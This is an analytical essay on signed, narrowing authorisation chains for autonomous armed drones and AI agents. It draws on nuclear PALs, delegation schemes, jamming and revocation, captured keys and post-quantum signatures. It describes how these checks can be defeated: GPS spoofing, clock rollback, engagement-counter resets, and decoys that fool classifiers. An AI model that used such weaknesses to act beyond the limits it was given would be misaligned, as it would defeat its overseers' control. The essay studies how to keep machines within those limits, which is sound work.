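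Bellovin objected in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that Blair had confused PALs with "use control systems", a related kind of safeguard. The distinction matters to the popular story that generals sabotaged Kennedy's order. That order, Memorandum 160, covered weapons in NATO commands. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that in August 1963 the Pentagon was still putting off a decision on Minuteman until it had a feasibility report. But Bellovin's objection does not support the denial, since his own slides repeated two months later that the code had been set to zeros.

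The documents favour Blair on the main point, that until 1977 a Minuteman crew had everything it needed to unlock its missiles, whatever one calls the zeros. The crew still had to turn its keys, and a launch still took a second vote, so no single person could have started a war by knowing the number. But the zeros meant that the missile force could launch without hearing from anyone outside it.

### British submarines

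Britain deliberately accepts that risk. In 2007 its government disclosed that British nuclear weapons had no PALs. A Trident submarine's commander can launch, with the crew's cooperation, without a code from ashore. In ordinary circumstances the crew would wait for an authenticated order from the prime minister, but only procedure and discipline enforce that wait.

Britain's submarines can launch their missiles without a code from ashore. Britain normally keeps one armed submarine on patrol, and a surprise attack could destroy the government in London before it could send a code. If the missiles needed one, an enemy might disarm the country by killing the people who held it. Each prime minister therefore grants authority in advance in a "letter of last resort", which stays sealed in a safe on board and tells the commander what to do if the government no longer exists.

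American submarines were once in a similar position. Knight-Boyle notes that their crews did not completely lose the technical ability to launch without contact until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device to the missiles. The United States also has airborne command posts that can transmit launch orders if those on the ground are destroyed. Requiring an external code is less risky for a country with several ways of sending it. Designers of small drones face the British problem with lower stakes but far more often, because of jamming.

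### How far the comparison with AI goes

A PAL works much like the permission check that Oktenli proposes for military AI. The circumstances are much less alike.

The American stockpile holds nearly four thousand nuclear warheads, whereas Ukraine builds small drones by the million. Technicians change the Minuteman codes once a year by visiting the launch facilities, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a visit can take up to 20 hours. At that rate, a squadron of 50 missiles requires up to 1,000 hours of work on site. Loading a key onto a drone over a cable is far quicker, but at five minutes each, 10,000 drones would still take more than 800 hours. Many drones also come down where the enemy can pick them up, while missiles stay in their silos.

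Nuclear weapons have also been used in war only in 1945, before PALs existed, so no PAL has ever had to open in combat. The record is decent evidence that locks help with "never", but the evidence for "always" comes only from tests and exercises. A lock on attack drones would have to open in combat every day. If it wrongly blocked one valid order in a thousand, an army launching 5,000 drones a day would see five false refusals each day, and its soldiers would look for a way around the lock. Minuteman crews broke the two-person rule merely because they were tired. Constant use would, however, reveal faults quickly enough for engineers to fix them.

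The lock itself need not be expensive. Wiesner called the price of equipping every weapon in Europe relatively small, and a chip that stores a key can be cheap enough for a disposable drone. The expensive part of nuclear control is everything around the lock. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space support the president's authority. No army could give each drone team a guarded safe, two vetted key-holders and a radio network built to survive a nuclear war. A force that copied the lock without these would have to decide who holds the codes and how they reach the front. The handling of codes is also where Minuteman lacked protection until 1977.

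The last supposed difference is speed, but nuclear decisions can also be fast. A president warned of incoming missiles might have less than ten minutes to decide. That is possible because planners spent years preparing the options and lawyers reviewed them, so the message only has to name a plan. Nobody has done this work for a truck that appears on a drone's camera. Even for nuclear weapons, the president's personal approval was too slow for air defence, the task with the least time to spare. Eisenhower's first advance permission covered air defence, and the head of North American air defence apparently kept a tightly restricted version of it until 1992. A force that wants machines to act in seconds faces the same choice between waiting for approval and giving it in advance. The likeliest way to keep a commander's authority in the process is to have the commander approve limits beforehand,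 in a form the machine can check.

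## Signed mission orders and limited delegation to machines

In an authorisation chain, each grant of authority can be no wider than the one above it. Such a chain can stop a genuine order from a major who had no right to give it, provided that someone has written down and signed the limits of the major's authority. Computer scientists worked out the mechanics of this kind of delegation in the 1990s. Researchers are now adapting them for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision, but the military versions are much less developed.

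### Grants that can only shrink

Carl Ellison and colleagues designed Simple Public Key Infrastructure (SPKI), a certificate format of the late 1990s, for this kind of delegation. An ordinary certificate ties a key to a name, and a computer must look up what the person with that name may do. An SPKI certificate grants a permission directly to a key until a set date, and specifies whether the holder may pass the permission on. To combine two certificates, a computer checks that the recipient of the first signed the second and was allowed to delegate, and then keeps only what both certificates permit.

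Macaroons, which Google researchers described in 2014, do something similar with message authentication codes. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a restriction, such as "only until 18:00", by using the current code as the key for computing a new one. The holder passes on the new code and keeps the old one. The recipient can add further restrictions but cannot remove any, because that would require the old code. But like any message authentication code, a macaroon cannot settle a dispute over who issued it, so an army that expects such disputes is better off with signatures.

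*Mandato* (2026), a civilian design for AI agents, states the narrowing rule compactly. A mandate has a set of permitted actions Σ, a set of conditions Γ and a period of validity V. A further mandate issued under it, with Σ′, Γ′ and V′, is valid only if:

Σ′ ⊆ Σ, Γ′ ⊇ Γ and V′ ⊆ V

The recipient of a mandate may do no more than the giver could, under at least the same conditions, and for no longer. Delegation may not weaken human oversight either. If the first mandate requires a person to confirm an action, the next one cannot make that action automatic. The machine has to verify every signature and check that each mandate stays within the one above it, since a valid signature on the last mandate does not show that its signer kept to those limits.

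*Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026), a proposal for fleets of robots, separates the right to ask for a task from the right to have it carried out. If robot A may task robot B, and B may task robot C, that does not give A authority over C. Under the proposal, a chain of tasking is admissible only if each link would be admissible by itself.

### A patrol order, checked line by line

In a hypothetical case, a colonel wants autonomous armed drones to patrol a district for three nights. She signs an order addressed to the cryptographic key of a captain who commands a drone company. The captain needs less authority than this to send out one drone for one night, so he signs a narrower order addressed to that drone.

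| Limit | Colonel's order | Captain's order |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The whole district, 12 km from north to south | The northern 5 km |
| Hours for attacks | 20:00 to 04:00 | 22:00 to 02:00 |
| Target class | Armed vehicles and radars | Armed vehicles |
| Maximum engagements | 4 | 1 |
| Expiry | 06:00 on 14 March | 06:00 on 12 March |
| Further delegation | Once | None |

The order's hours limit when a drone may attack each night, and its expiry ends the whole order even if nobody remembers to cancel it.

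The drone then works through the chain:

1. It verifies the colonel's signature with a public key that technicians loaded before launch.
2. It confirms that her order names the captain's key and lets him delegate, and verifies his signature.
3. It compares the two orders line by line, and rejects the captain's if any of his limits is wider than hers.
4. It confirms that the captain's order names this drone and has not expired.
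5. Before each attack, it compares the proposed target with the captain's limits, using its own clock, its position and its count of engagements so far.

At 22:50 the drone's target-recognition software reports an armed vehicle 300 metres south of the captain's line. The drone does not attack, because the vehicle is inside the colonel's area but outside the area covered by the captain's narrower order.

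At 23:40 the software reports an armed vehicle two kilometres inside the northern sector. The place, time and target class all fit the order, and the drone has not yet attacked anything, so the check passes. The drone attacks, and its attack count goes from 0 to 1.

At 00:30 another armed vehicle appears on the same road. Both signatures are as valid as they were fifty minutes earlier, and the target fits the order just as well, but the drone does not attack because it has already used its one authorised engagement.

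*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes a server that sits between a language model and a drone and treats the model as an "untrusted commander". The server puts each command through a fixed series of checks, such as the sender's permissions, the drone's state, its altitude and speed, and a geofence (a boundary the drone may not cross). When a command fails, the server returns the rule it broke and a remedy, which is more helpful than a refusal without a reason. A fault in the checking software also blocks the command. For destructive commands, the server sends an "are you sure?" prompt and waits for a one-time code, but the model sends the code back, so this step may catch a slip but is not evidence that a person agreed.

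A limit on engagements in each order does not limit the total for a group of machines. Suppose the captain signs six orders like this one, for six drones. Each permits one attack, which is within the colonel's limit of four, so every chain passes, but together the drones may attack six times. No drone can detect the excess by checking its own chain. Either the captain's planning software has to keep a running total, or the drones have to share a count over the radio. To limit the group's total, *Law at the Speed of AI* provides for a separate mandate with combined ceilings for the whole group.

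Checks on the drone's state also depend on the accuracy of its instruments. A false GPS signal that shifted the calculated position half a kilometre north would have caused the drone to attack at 22:50 instead of refusing, even with all the cryptography intact. If the engagement count returned to zero after a restart, the drone could use its full allowance of engagements again.

### Borrowing from office software

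The most developed work on delegating to AI concerns agents that book flights and read files. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose three linked documents called tokens. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two, for example by their hashes. It can also state the scope of the task, when the token expires and where to check whether it has been revoked.

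The arrangement records the person and the software separately. Many agents today log in as their user, so the service they log in to cannot tell which of them acted. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends tokens that name both the user who delegated and the agent that acted. In the military case, the drone should likewise have its own key and never sign with the captain's.

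According to *AI Identity* (2026), no widely deployed token format carries a chain of delegations that a recipient can verify cryptographically. OAuth 2.0, the civilian standard that lets an app read someone's calendar, for example, assumes that a person is present to consent and that permission passes only once, from the user to the app. An army that wanted a verifiable chain would have to build its own format or wait for a standard.

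Fernández-Fernández built a proof of concept that ties an agent, its request, the circumstances and the applicable policy together in one zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without seeing the private data behind it. Coalition partners might want to verify that a request met an ally's rules without reading all the details. But the prototype is civilian and implements only selected parts of the model.

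South and colleagues also distinguish between limiting which resources an agent may use and limiting which tasks it may do. Ordinary software can enforce limits on resources, since files and accounts are easy to list. Tasks are harder to define, and people prefer to describe them in plain language, which the researchers consider too unreliable to serve as a policy by itself. They suggest that a language model translate the user's wishes into formal rules, which the user then corrects and approves. They left testing of the translation for later.

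A few lines of conventional code can check most of the patrol order, for example by comparing the drone's position with a boundary or the time with a deadline. But checking the target class requires AI to identify whether an object on the drone's camera is an armed vehicle.

### Three military proposals

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", a document that commanders would sign before a deployment to authorise what an autonomous system may do while nobody is able to intervene. The idea comes from the advance care directive, in which patients set out the treatment they would accept if they could no longer decide. A team of commanders, lawyers, engineers and simulation specialists would prepare the control directive by rehearsing scenarios at a speed people can follow. They would slow down a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds and speed up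 an underwater patrol on which almost nothing happens.

Devitt lists nine things such a directive might contain, including the machine's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the authorised missions, the commander's attitude to risk, the division of responsibility between manufacturer and commander, and the records to keep for later review. The chapter does not describe a cryptographic scheme or work through a complete directive. It is mainly useful as an account of what to think through before signing one.

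Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. Studies have largely failed to link advance care directives to the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change in unforeseen ways. Devitt replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that its agreement will not change later. Both points are true, but they answer only part of the problem, because circumstances also change, at least as fast in a war as in a hospital.

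Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University in Washington propose a more ambitious but much vaguer model, Synthesized Command and Control, which would build a commander's intent into the AI as constraints and weights. Their Breaking Defense article *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) argues that by the time software requests approval for a strike, it may already have positioned forces and ranked the targets, so the person approving has little left to decide. Requiring approval at every earlier step would lose the speed that made the software attractive.

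That diagnosis seems right, but the remedy is hard to assess. The article represents an AI system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), in which low frequencies stand for slow-changing things, such as the commander's intent, and high frequencies for quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or damps each part to produce the governed behaviour, S(f). The text defines S(f) as the system's actual behaviour, but the caption to the diagram defines it as "supervisory constraints". The article also doesn't explain how to measure the frequency of a decision, such as one to attack a lorry, so for now the mathematics is a metaphor. The article contains no signatures, code or tests, though its authors are working on a version that uses fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth between yes and no.

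Annett and Giordano are more concrete in their other articles. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), they call for immediate human evaluation and approval of any function that designates or engages a target. In *Losing the Loop* (2026), they call for mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds, transparent outputs and auditable decision logs. An authorisation chain could enforce the checkpoints, and *Mandato*'s rule that oversight may not weaken would prevent a subordinate from quietly dropping one.

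The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which *Law at the Speed of AI* set out in November 2026, comes closest to the patrol order. A planner writes the mission plan in the usual format of a military operation order and adds programmable clauses. Each clause pairs a paragraph of the order with a fixed rule that states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice required. The plan takes effect when the approving officer signs it. Each delegation down the chain of command produces a credential under a "permission ceiling", so authority can only narrow.

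In the paper's fictional exercise, Operation ACME VIGIL, an uncrewed search-and-rescue aircraft flies through alpine terrain under such a plan. Four clauses run on a dedicated chip in the aircraft and two on a server. The chip tests every manoeuvre and blocks those outside the plan, even when the mountains have cut the link. When contact returns, the aircraft sends back its records and the server runs its two clauses on them. The design is sensible for the easy part of the problem, which is keeping an aircraft's manoeuvres inside a plan. The aircraft in the exercise never has to decide what counts as a target.

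The architecture has more supporting work than the other two proposals, but little that a weapons buyer could inspect. Simulations on a supercomputer are comparing the harm AI agents cause with and without it, but the paper appeared before there were results. The authors leave the mechanics of delegated credentials and the permission ceiling to another paper, and have yet to prove that authority can never grow along a chain of delegation. Neither gap looks like a serious obstacle, since SPKI handled simpler permissions decades ago, but a patrol order depends on exactly these parts. None of the three proposals reports a military user.

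### What "armed vehicle" means to a drone

Even if all of this works, and the drone verifies the colonel's and the captain's signatures on orders that specify "armed vehicles", its software must still decide whether an image shows one. The signatures do not affect how it makes that decision. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, makes the same general point: a signature "does not prove that a mission is safe or correctly written". Nor does a signature prevent misuse when the signed limits are too broad. The design therefore adds checks on the robot's actual state and an independent safety mechanism.

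A drone identifies an "armed vehicle" without a soldier's understanding of the term. Its classifier, the software that recognises objects, compares the image with patterns learned from labelled examples and produces a label and a score. If the label matches the target class in the order, the check passes. The score measures how well the image fits the learned patterns, not the probability that the target is there. Devitt imagines a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95% confidence when the only things in front of it are cardboard cut-outs of wheels that the enemy has put there to fool it.

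A classifier's ordinary errors could do more damage than attempts to fool it with cardboard. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of armed vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of unarmed ones. Over one night it sees 1,000 vehicles in the district, of which 20 are armed. It correctly flags 19 armed vehicles and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 unarmed ones. Only 28% of the 68 flagged vehicles are armed. A drone that attacks one of the 68 at random will probably hit an unarmed vehicle, such as a farmer's pickup, even if the order is authentic and the drone stays within every limit that the captain set.

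Even a perfect classifier would not settle what the words describing a target class cover. A police van may carry rifles. A gun truck is still armed while its crew is surrendering, but attacking the crew then would be a crime. *Law at the Speed of AI* compares approval in advance to an investor's instruction to buy or sell shares at set prices, where the resulting trade is fairly attributed to the investor. The comparison suits the drone's area and hours, which are numbers that everyone reads the same way, but not the target class. The paper acknowledges that a clause does not constrain anything its drafter forgot. It also leaves the legal judgments about telling soldiers from civilians, and about proportionate harm, to the commander and the legal officer.

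Defenders of signed orders reasonably reply that limits that need no interpretation still hold when the classifier fails. South and colleagues make this argument for office software: somebody may trick the agent, but its permissions still restrict the harm it can do. If an order allows one strike in the northern sector between 22:00 and 02:00, a drone that mistakes a pickup for a gun truck can act on that mistake only once, in that sector and during those hours. These limits don't protect the pickup's driver, but a colonel who distrusts the classifier can limit the order to a road that civilians have already left.

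The order could also specify the software by including a hash of the classifier, and the drone could confirm before launch that it is running exactly that version. The colonel would then be approving attacks on whatever that version identifies as armed vehicles, and could look at its test results before signing. Without this check, engineers could retrain the classifier after she signed and change what her order permits without changing its text. *Law at the Speed of AI* has a similar provision, which ties each system's registration to the state of its model and makes an unauthorised update grounds for revocation.

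Specifying the software version in the order is the most useful answer to the objection, and any signed order for an autonomous weapon should probably do so. An investigator would at least know which software had interpreted the order, and could run it again. But fixing the version does not make the software accurate. Tests in clear weather are a poor guide to how it will perform in fog, and the enemy can choose decoys or disguises that the tests did not cover.

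### Commander's intent

Intent is harder to sign usefully, because commanders leave it open on purpose. The US Army's doctrine of mission command, as War on the Rocks summarises it, empowers subordinates to decide based on competence, mutual trust and a shared understanding of what the commander wants. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that only the intent should be centralised, so that subordinates can decide and act as independently as possible. An intent such as "keep the enemy from reinforcing the bridge before dawn" names no targets or methods, because the commander expects surprises. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

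Even when signed, that sentence gives the drone nothing to compare with a map. Annett and Giordano wrote in 2025 that AI systems "cannot yet accurately interpret intent". Language models have improved a great deal since, and a current one could probably turn the sentence into a sensible list of tasks. But the colonel's signature would cover only the sentence, so nobody would have approved the list.

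One solution is to adapt the procedure South and colleagues suggest for office files. A language model drafts formal limits from the commander's intent, and the commander corrects and signs them. Her signature then covers limits that the drone can check. The weak point is her review, since a tired officer may approve a draft she has barely read.

Another approach is to use the machine's interpretation of the intent only as a reason against an action. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes software that can assess a proposed act against a standard written in plain language. If the act satisfies the fixed clause but conflicts with the standard, the system refers it to a person before going ahead. Components that learn from experience may narrow a machine's authority but never widen it. A machine that misinterprets the intent might therefore miss an opportunity, but the error could not give it any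 new authority.

Limiting a drone to its signed order removes the initiative that mission command exists to encourage. If the vehicle that the drone found at 22:50, 300 metres south of the captain's line, were firing on the captain's own soldiers, a lieutenant on the spot would know that the captain cared more about those soldiers than about the boundary, and would cross it and explain later. The drone could not cross it without a wider order. The captain could sign one in seconds, because the colonel's order covers that ground, but the drone would still have to receive it.

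## Authorisation when the link is lost or the weapon is captured

The captain can sign a wider order in seconds, but a drone that the enemy is jamming will not receive it, nor will it receive an order to stop. Disconnected operation, which means working without a reliable link to headquarters, is the hardest technical obstacle for authorisation chains because a drone cannot tell on its own whether the signer has since withdrawn an order. If it carries the right public key, it can do the other checks alone, verifying who signed the order, what the order permits and when it expires.

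### An order cancelled at 22:15

The captain's patrol order permitted one attack on an armed vehicle in the northern sector between 22:00 and 02:00, and the drone made that attack at 23:40. Suppose now that the enemy starts jamming at 22:05. At 22:15 the colonel learns that a local militia, which drives pickups fitted with machine guns, has switched to her side, and she cancels the order. The jamming stops the cancellation from reaching the drone. At 23:40 the drone finds one of the militia's pickups, runs all its checks and attacks, because both signatures are genuine and the pickup is within every limit.

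The cancelled order stays dangerous until 02:00, three and three-quarter hours after the colonel withdrew it. In general, if a grant expires at time T, the commander cancels it at time c, and contact returns at time r, then:

exposure = min(T, r) − c

If contact does not return before the grant expires, the exposure is T − c, the whole remaining life of the grant. Stronger cryptography does not shorten this period, so a designer can reduce it only by setting an earlier expiry time T.

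An earlier T can also block attacks that the commander wants. If the order lapsed half an hour after the drone's last contact with headquarters, the drone would stop attacking at 22:35 and the militia's pickup would survive. But suppose the militia had not changed sides, and the pickup was on its way to attack the captain's soldiers. The drone would then have no authority to attack a valid target that its commander wanted hit.

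Suppose a drone keeps its authority for L hours after losing contact, and the blackout lasts B hours. If B is longer than L, the drone can act for L hours on an order that someone may have cancelled, then spends B − L hours unable to act on an order that may still stand. The two periods always add up to B, so changing the expiry time shortens one only by lengthening the other. In a nine-hour blackout, a two-hour limit makes them two and seven hours, while an eight-hour limit makes them eight and one. To improve on this trade-off, a force has to shorten the blackout or reduce what the drone may do while it is out of contact but still authorised.

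The enemy can also affect how long the blackout lasts. A jammer can disarm every drone in the area, without breaking any code, if the drones stop when headquarters doesn't renew their orders. Jamming can also keep a cancelled order in force if the drones continue until they receive a cancellation. Most enemies would rather disarm the drones, so armies have a reason to dislike short expiry times.

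Revocation lists help only a little. Technicians can load the latest list before take-off, but it covers only cancellations made before then. Another drone that has received a later cancellation can pass it on, and the signature prevents the relaying drone from altering it. However, a drone that receives nothing cannot determine whether no cancellation was sent or jamming blocked it.

### Jamming and onboard targeting in Ukraine

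Watling and Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by video, failed to reach their targets. The figure covers all causes of failure, not only jamming, and varied with the sector and the pilot's skill. In March 2025 CSIS put the success rate of manually piloted drones at 10 to 20%, against 70 to 80% for drones with autonomous navigation. These are wartime estimates, not results of controlled trials, and both sides have changed their equipment since, but they explain why armies want software that keeps working after the link drops.

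Much of that software only steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming and terrain often cut the signal, after the pilot has picked a target on the video. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. The order could become wrong in that time, for example if a child runs into the road. But expiry is a minor problem for these drones, because a commander at headquarters would hardly have time to cancel the order even if the link held.

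The problem is much more serious for a drone that searches for its own targets, as Russia's V2U reportedly does, because its exposure can last for the rest of the flight. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. In the terms used above, the cable shortens B. But the cable also limits range and can snag or break, so the drone still needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact.

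### Authority that shrinks with time

Campbell (2026), in *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, proposes a design for drones and sensors that spend hours or weeks out of contact. The design reduces what a machine may do while the link is down. Command, legal and safety staff each sign a package before a mission that sets the limits of the machine's authority, including machine-readable rules of engagement. A separate, hardened component checks every action the AI proposes against the package, so the AI cannot bypass the limits.

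The package also contains a schedule for withdrawing authority. The default version is:

| Time since last verified contact | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Under 24 hours | Everything the package authorises | Nothing within the package |
| 24 to 48 hours | Sensing, classifying, reporting | Recommending attacks |
| 48 to 72 hours | Passive sensing, status reports | Active classification, targeting |
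| Over 72 hours | Self-preservation, a beacon | All mission actions |

Staggered expiry times are better than a single one. A drone that has lost the authority to recommend attacks can still watch a road, and its recordings may be useful when contact returns. If the captain is wrong about how long the jamming will last, he loses the drone's functions gradually instead of all at once.

The default thresholds fit neither of the paper's own examples. In one, four to eight surveillance drones fly for 8 to 12 hours, so they land before the first reduction in authority. In the other, ground sensors work for 30 days over an intermittent link that carries a few bits per second. Under the default schedule, a sensor that could not verify its authority for three days would stop all mission work. Campbell lets planners change the thresholds for each mission but does not work out a schedule for either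 case. The patrol drone would need thresholds measured in minutes. For instance, it might lose the authority to start an attack after ten minutes without contact but keep the authority to track and report until it landed.

Time out of contact is also a crude measure of risk. A day-old order is probably still appropriate on a front that has not moved for a month, but a twenty-minute-old order may be obsolete during ceasefire talks. The officers who sign the package would have to guess which situation the drone will be in.

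Campbell's scheme also lets nearby machines confirm one another's identity, which keeps confidence in that identity high for 48 hours instead of 24. This is a reasonable way to detect an impostor, but it does not reveal that an order has been cancelled, because the nearby machines are usually jammed too and have not received the cancellation either.

He estimates that the checks would take about 15 milliseconds per decision on a modest embedded processor, give or take 40%. He has not built the system, so he projected this figure from published benchmarks and comparable software. A small neural network that monitors for abnormal behaviour accounts for 10 of the 15 milliseconds. Even a delay ten times longer would rarely matter for a patrol drone.

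Nobody has tried the design on an armed mission, even on paper. The surveillance drones in the example may not attack on their own, and the ground sensors only detect and report. Under the architecture, a disconnected machine may carry out an attack only with a commander's approval, which may be "time-limited", and otherwise must wait. Whoever writes the package must make the hardest decision, which is how long the approval should last.

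There is little evidence from the field. Campbell leaves pilot projects with military units to future work, though he cites a US Army effort that identified 58 capabilities needed for "zero trust" in tactical units. Zero trust means security that keeps rechecking users and devices instead of trusting anyone already on the network. DARPA's helicopter tests did not cover jamming.

### Return, hold fire or carry on

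Every drone needs an instruction for when its authorisation expires or its link is lost. It can fly home, hold fire and wait, or continue on its last order, and each choice puts different people at risk.

| Fallback | If the order still stands | If the commander has cancelled it |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Soldiers lose the drone's support, and the enemy may follow it to its crew | The cancelled attack does not happen |
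| Hold fire and wait | Soldiers wait without support, and the drone may run out of power over enemy ground | The attack does not happen, but the enemy may recover the drone |
| Continue | The attack goes ahead as planned | People near the target bear the cost, whether civilians, allies or enemies who have surrendered |

Returning is often impossible. A small attack drone may not have enough battery for the trip back, and one that navigates by GPS may not find its way through jamming. Holding fire is risky even though it sounds cautious. The soldiers whom the drone was protecting may die, and somebody may have to account for their deaths too.

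An army that sets the fallback rule alone will probably choose to let drones continue after they lose their link. When a drone stops working, the army's own soldiers see the consequences the same day and complain, but the driver of a wrongly targeted pickup has no way to complain to the people who set the rule. This is a good reason to have the lawyers in Campbell's scheme sign the fallback rule as well as the target limits.

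No fallback is right for every task. A drone that loses contact eighteen seconds from a target its pilot chose should usually continue, since turning away could send it into something else. A patrol over a road that civilians use should hold fire. A system defending a ship against incoming missiles may have to continue for hours, for the same reason that Eisenhower gave air defence units authority in advance. The signed order should therefore name the fallback, so that the colonel can match it to the mission and an investigator can see that she chose it rather than inheriting the manufacturer's default.

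### What the enemy finds in the wreckage

How much an enemy gains from a captured drone depends on which keys were on board. If all the drones in a fleet share one secret key, as can happen when MAVLink is set up carelessly, anyone who extracts it from one drone can command the others. Giving each drone a different key limits the damage to the captured one.

Signatures are safer, because the drone never holds the colonel's private key. The enemy may still extract the drone's own private key and sign false reports with it. Headquarters can reject those reports as soon as it knows about the capture, but other drones that are out of contact will keep accepting them.

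Losing the captain's command post would be worse. If the enemy took his card and PIN at 20:00 on 11 March, they could sign orders within the colonel's limits until her grant to him expired at 06:00 on 14 March, 58 hours later. Only drones that had received the revocation would reject these orders. Grants should therefore be shorter for people near the front than for those far behind it, though people near the front are also the most likely to lose contact.

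Some devices erase their keys when someone opens the case. The mechanism has to tolerate rough handling, because a drone that erases its keys after every hard landing is useless. An enemy can also take a captured chip to a laboratory and spend months trying to extract its keys. It is safer to assume that the enemy will eventually succeed, and to make sure the keys expire before then.

The signed package is valuable to the enemy even without the keys. Campbell recognises that capture may expose the limits in it, and proposes a separate package for each platform. His example limits include a minimum classification confidence of 95% and a maximum of three targeting recommendations an hour. An enemy who read these would know how good a disguise has to be and how many decoys would use up the hourly allowance. The schedule for shrinking authority would show how long to keep jamming.

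Expiry times depend on a clock that the drone can trust. Ordinary drift is harmless, since a cheap quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million gains or loses less than two seconds a day, but resets and tampering are dangerous. A restart can set the clock back, as on a PX4 drone, making expired orders look valid again. GPS cannot safely correct the time if the enemy is faking the signal.

Campbell proposes comparing the machine's clock with the start time in the signed package. If the clock shows an earlier time, the machine treats this as tampering and gives up all autonomous authority. This catches a dead battery that resets the date to 1970, but not an attacker who winds the clock back to an hour after the mission began. To catch the attacker, he relies on a counter in secure hardware that can only go up. He advises that platforms without such hardware should not depend on shrinking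 authority for security-critical decisions, and should have a human approve anything consequential. Many cheap attack drones would lack the hardware, and they are among the drones most likely to lose contact with a human.

Campbell's machines store a record of every decision and upload it when contact returns. Staff then review any departures from the package, check that nobody has altered the AI model, and renew the machine's authority. This works for a drone that returns, but a munition that explodes on its target destroys its log, and a drone that crashes behind enemy lines leaves its log with the enemy. An investigator who finds a gap may be unable to tell whether jamming, an explosion or an officer trying to hide something caused it.

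Without a link, the captain's six drones also cannot keep the shared count of attacks that would hold them to the colonel's limit of four. The safe method is to allot one attack each to four of the drones before take-off and none to the other two. The total then stays within the limit however heavy the jamming, but a drone with no allowance may be the only one that finds a target.

### Sending a signature over a slow radio

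A new order or a cancellation sometimes gets through a gap in the jamming, so it matters how long the message takes to send. Most systems today use short signatures, but the replacements designed to withstand future quantum computers are much longer and so take longer to send.

A large enough quantum computer could work out a private key from its public key in the widely used elliptic-curve schemes. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard*, published in August 2024, specifies a replacement called ML-DSA in three strengths. Its security depends on the difficulty of solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA, another standard, relies only on hashes. FN-DSA, a more compact lattice scheme, was still a draft in January 2026.

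The time to send a signature is its length in bytes, times eight, divided by the speed of the link. At 2,400 bits per second, a rate that long-range military radios use in poor conditions, the results are:

| Code or signature | Bytes | Seconds to send |
|---|---|---|
| Message authentication code | 32 | 0.1 |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | 64 | 0.2 |
| FN-DSA-512 (draft) | 666 | 2.2 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 | 11.0 |
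| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 15.4 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 | 26.2 |

A chain takes longer to send than a single signature. To send the patrol order, headquarters would have to transmit the colonel's signature, the captain's signature and, unless the drone already had it, the captain's public key. With ML-DSA-65, these total 8,570 bytes and take almost 29 seconds to send, not counting the order itself. With elliptic curves, they take about half a second.

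Interference makes the difference larger. If one bit in 10,000 is still wrong after error correction, a 64-byte signature arrives undamaged about 95% of the time, but an ML-DSA-65 signature only about 7%. Radios split long messages into packets and resend the damaged ones, but this lengthens the transmission and makes the command post easier for the enemy to locate.

Most of these bytes need not travel by radio, because technicians can load the signed package over a cable and the drone can check it before take-off. Campbell also reserves signatures for messages that someone may later need as evidence. In his example, a sensor's signed report of a vehicle takes 3,428 bytes, compared with 123 in the older format, while a routine report with a message authentication code takes 91. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which reports to sign.

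A cancellation can be short too, if the colonel prepares it. Before the flight she picks a random 32-byte number and puts its hash in the signed order. To cancel, she broadcasts the number, and the drone hashes it and checks the result against the order. Nobody who captures the drone can work out the number from the hash. Sending the number takes a tenth of a second, so she can repeat it every few seconds until it gets through. The same method can renew an order for another hour. It works only for messages she prepared beforehand, so she could not have used it to move the captain's line 300 metres south.

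### Replacing the algorithms

There is little time to choose under CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms for national security systems. New acquisitions must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). For general-purpose signatures the list requires ML-DSA-87, the strongest version, so the 15-second figure applies to an American system of this kind, not the 11-second one. Existing equipment has longer. The NSA's original timetable, as Campbell summarises it, gave software signing and network equipment until 2030 to switch completely, and constrained devices until 2033. A 2026 executive order moved the general federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

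On 30 November 2026, a month before the acquisition rule was due to start, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem that ML-DSA depends on. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, assessed it the same day. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that if the number of structured components in the lattice stays fixed, the attack's running time grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the size of each component. Security therefore increases much more slowly with n than cryptographers had believed.

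ML-DSA instead gets its strength from adding more components while keeping n at 256, and at those sizes the new attack is far slower than the attacks already known. With this attack, even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break the weakest version. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concluded that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to speed up the transition. But CIRG expects the attack to improve, and Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

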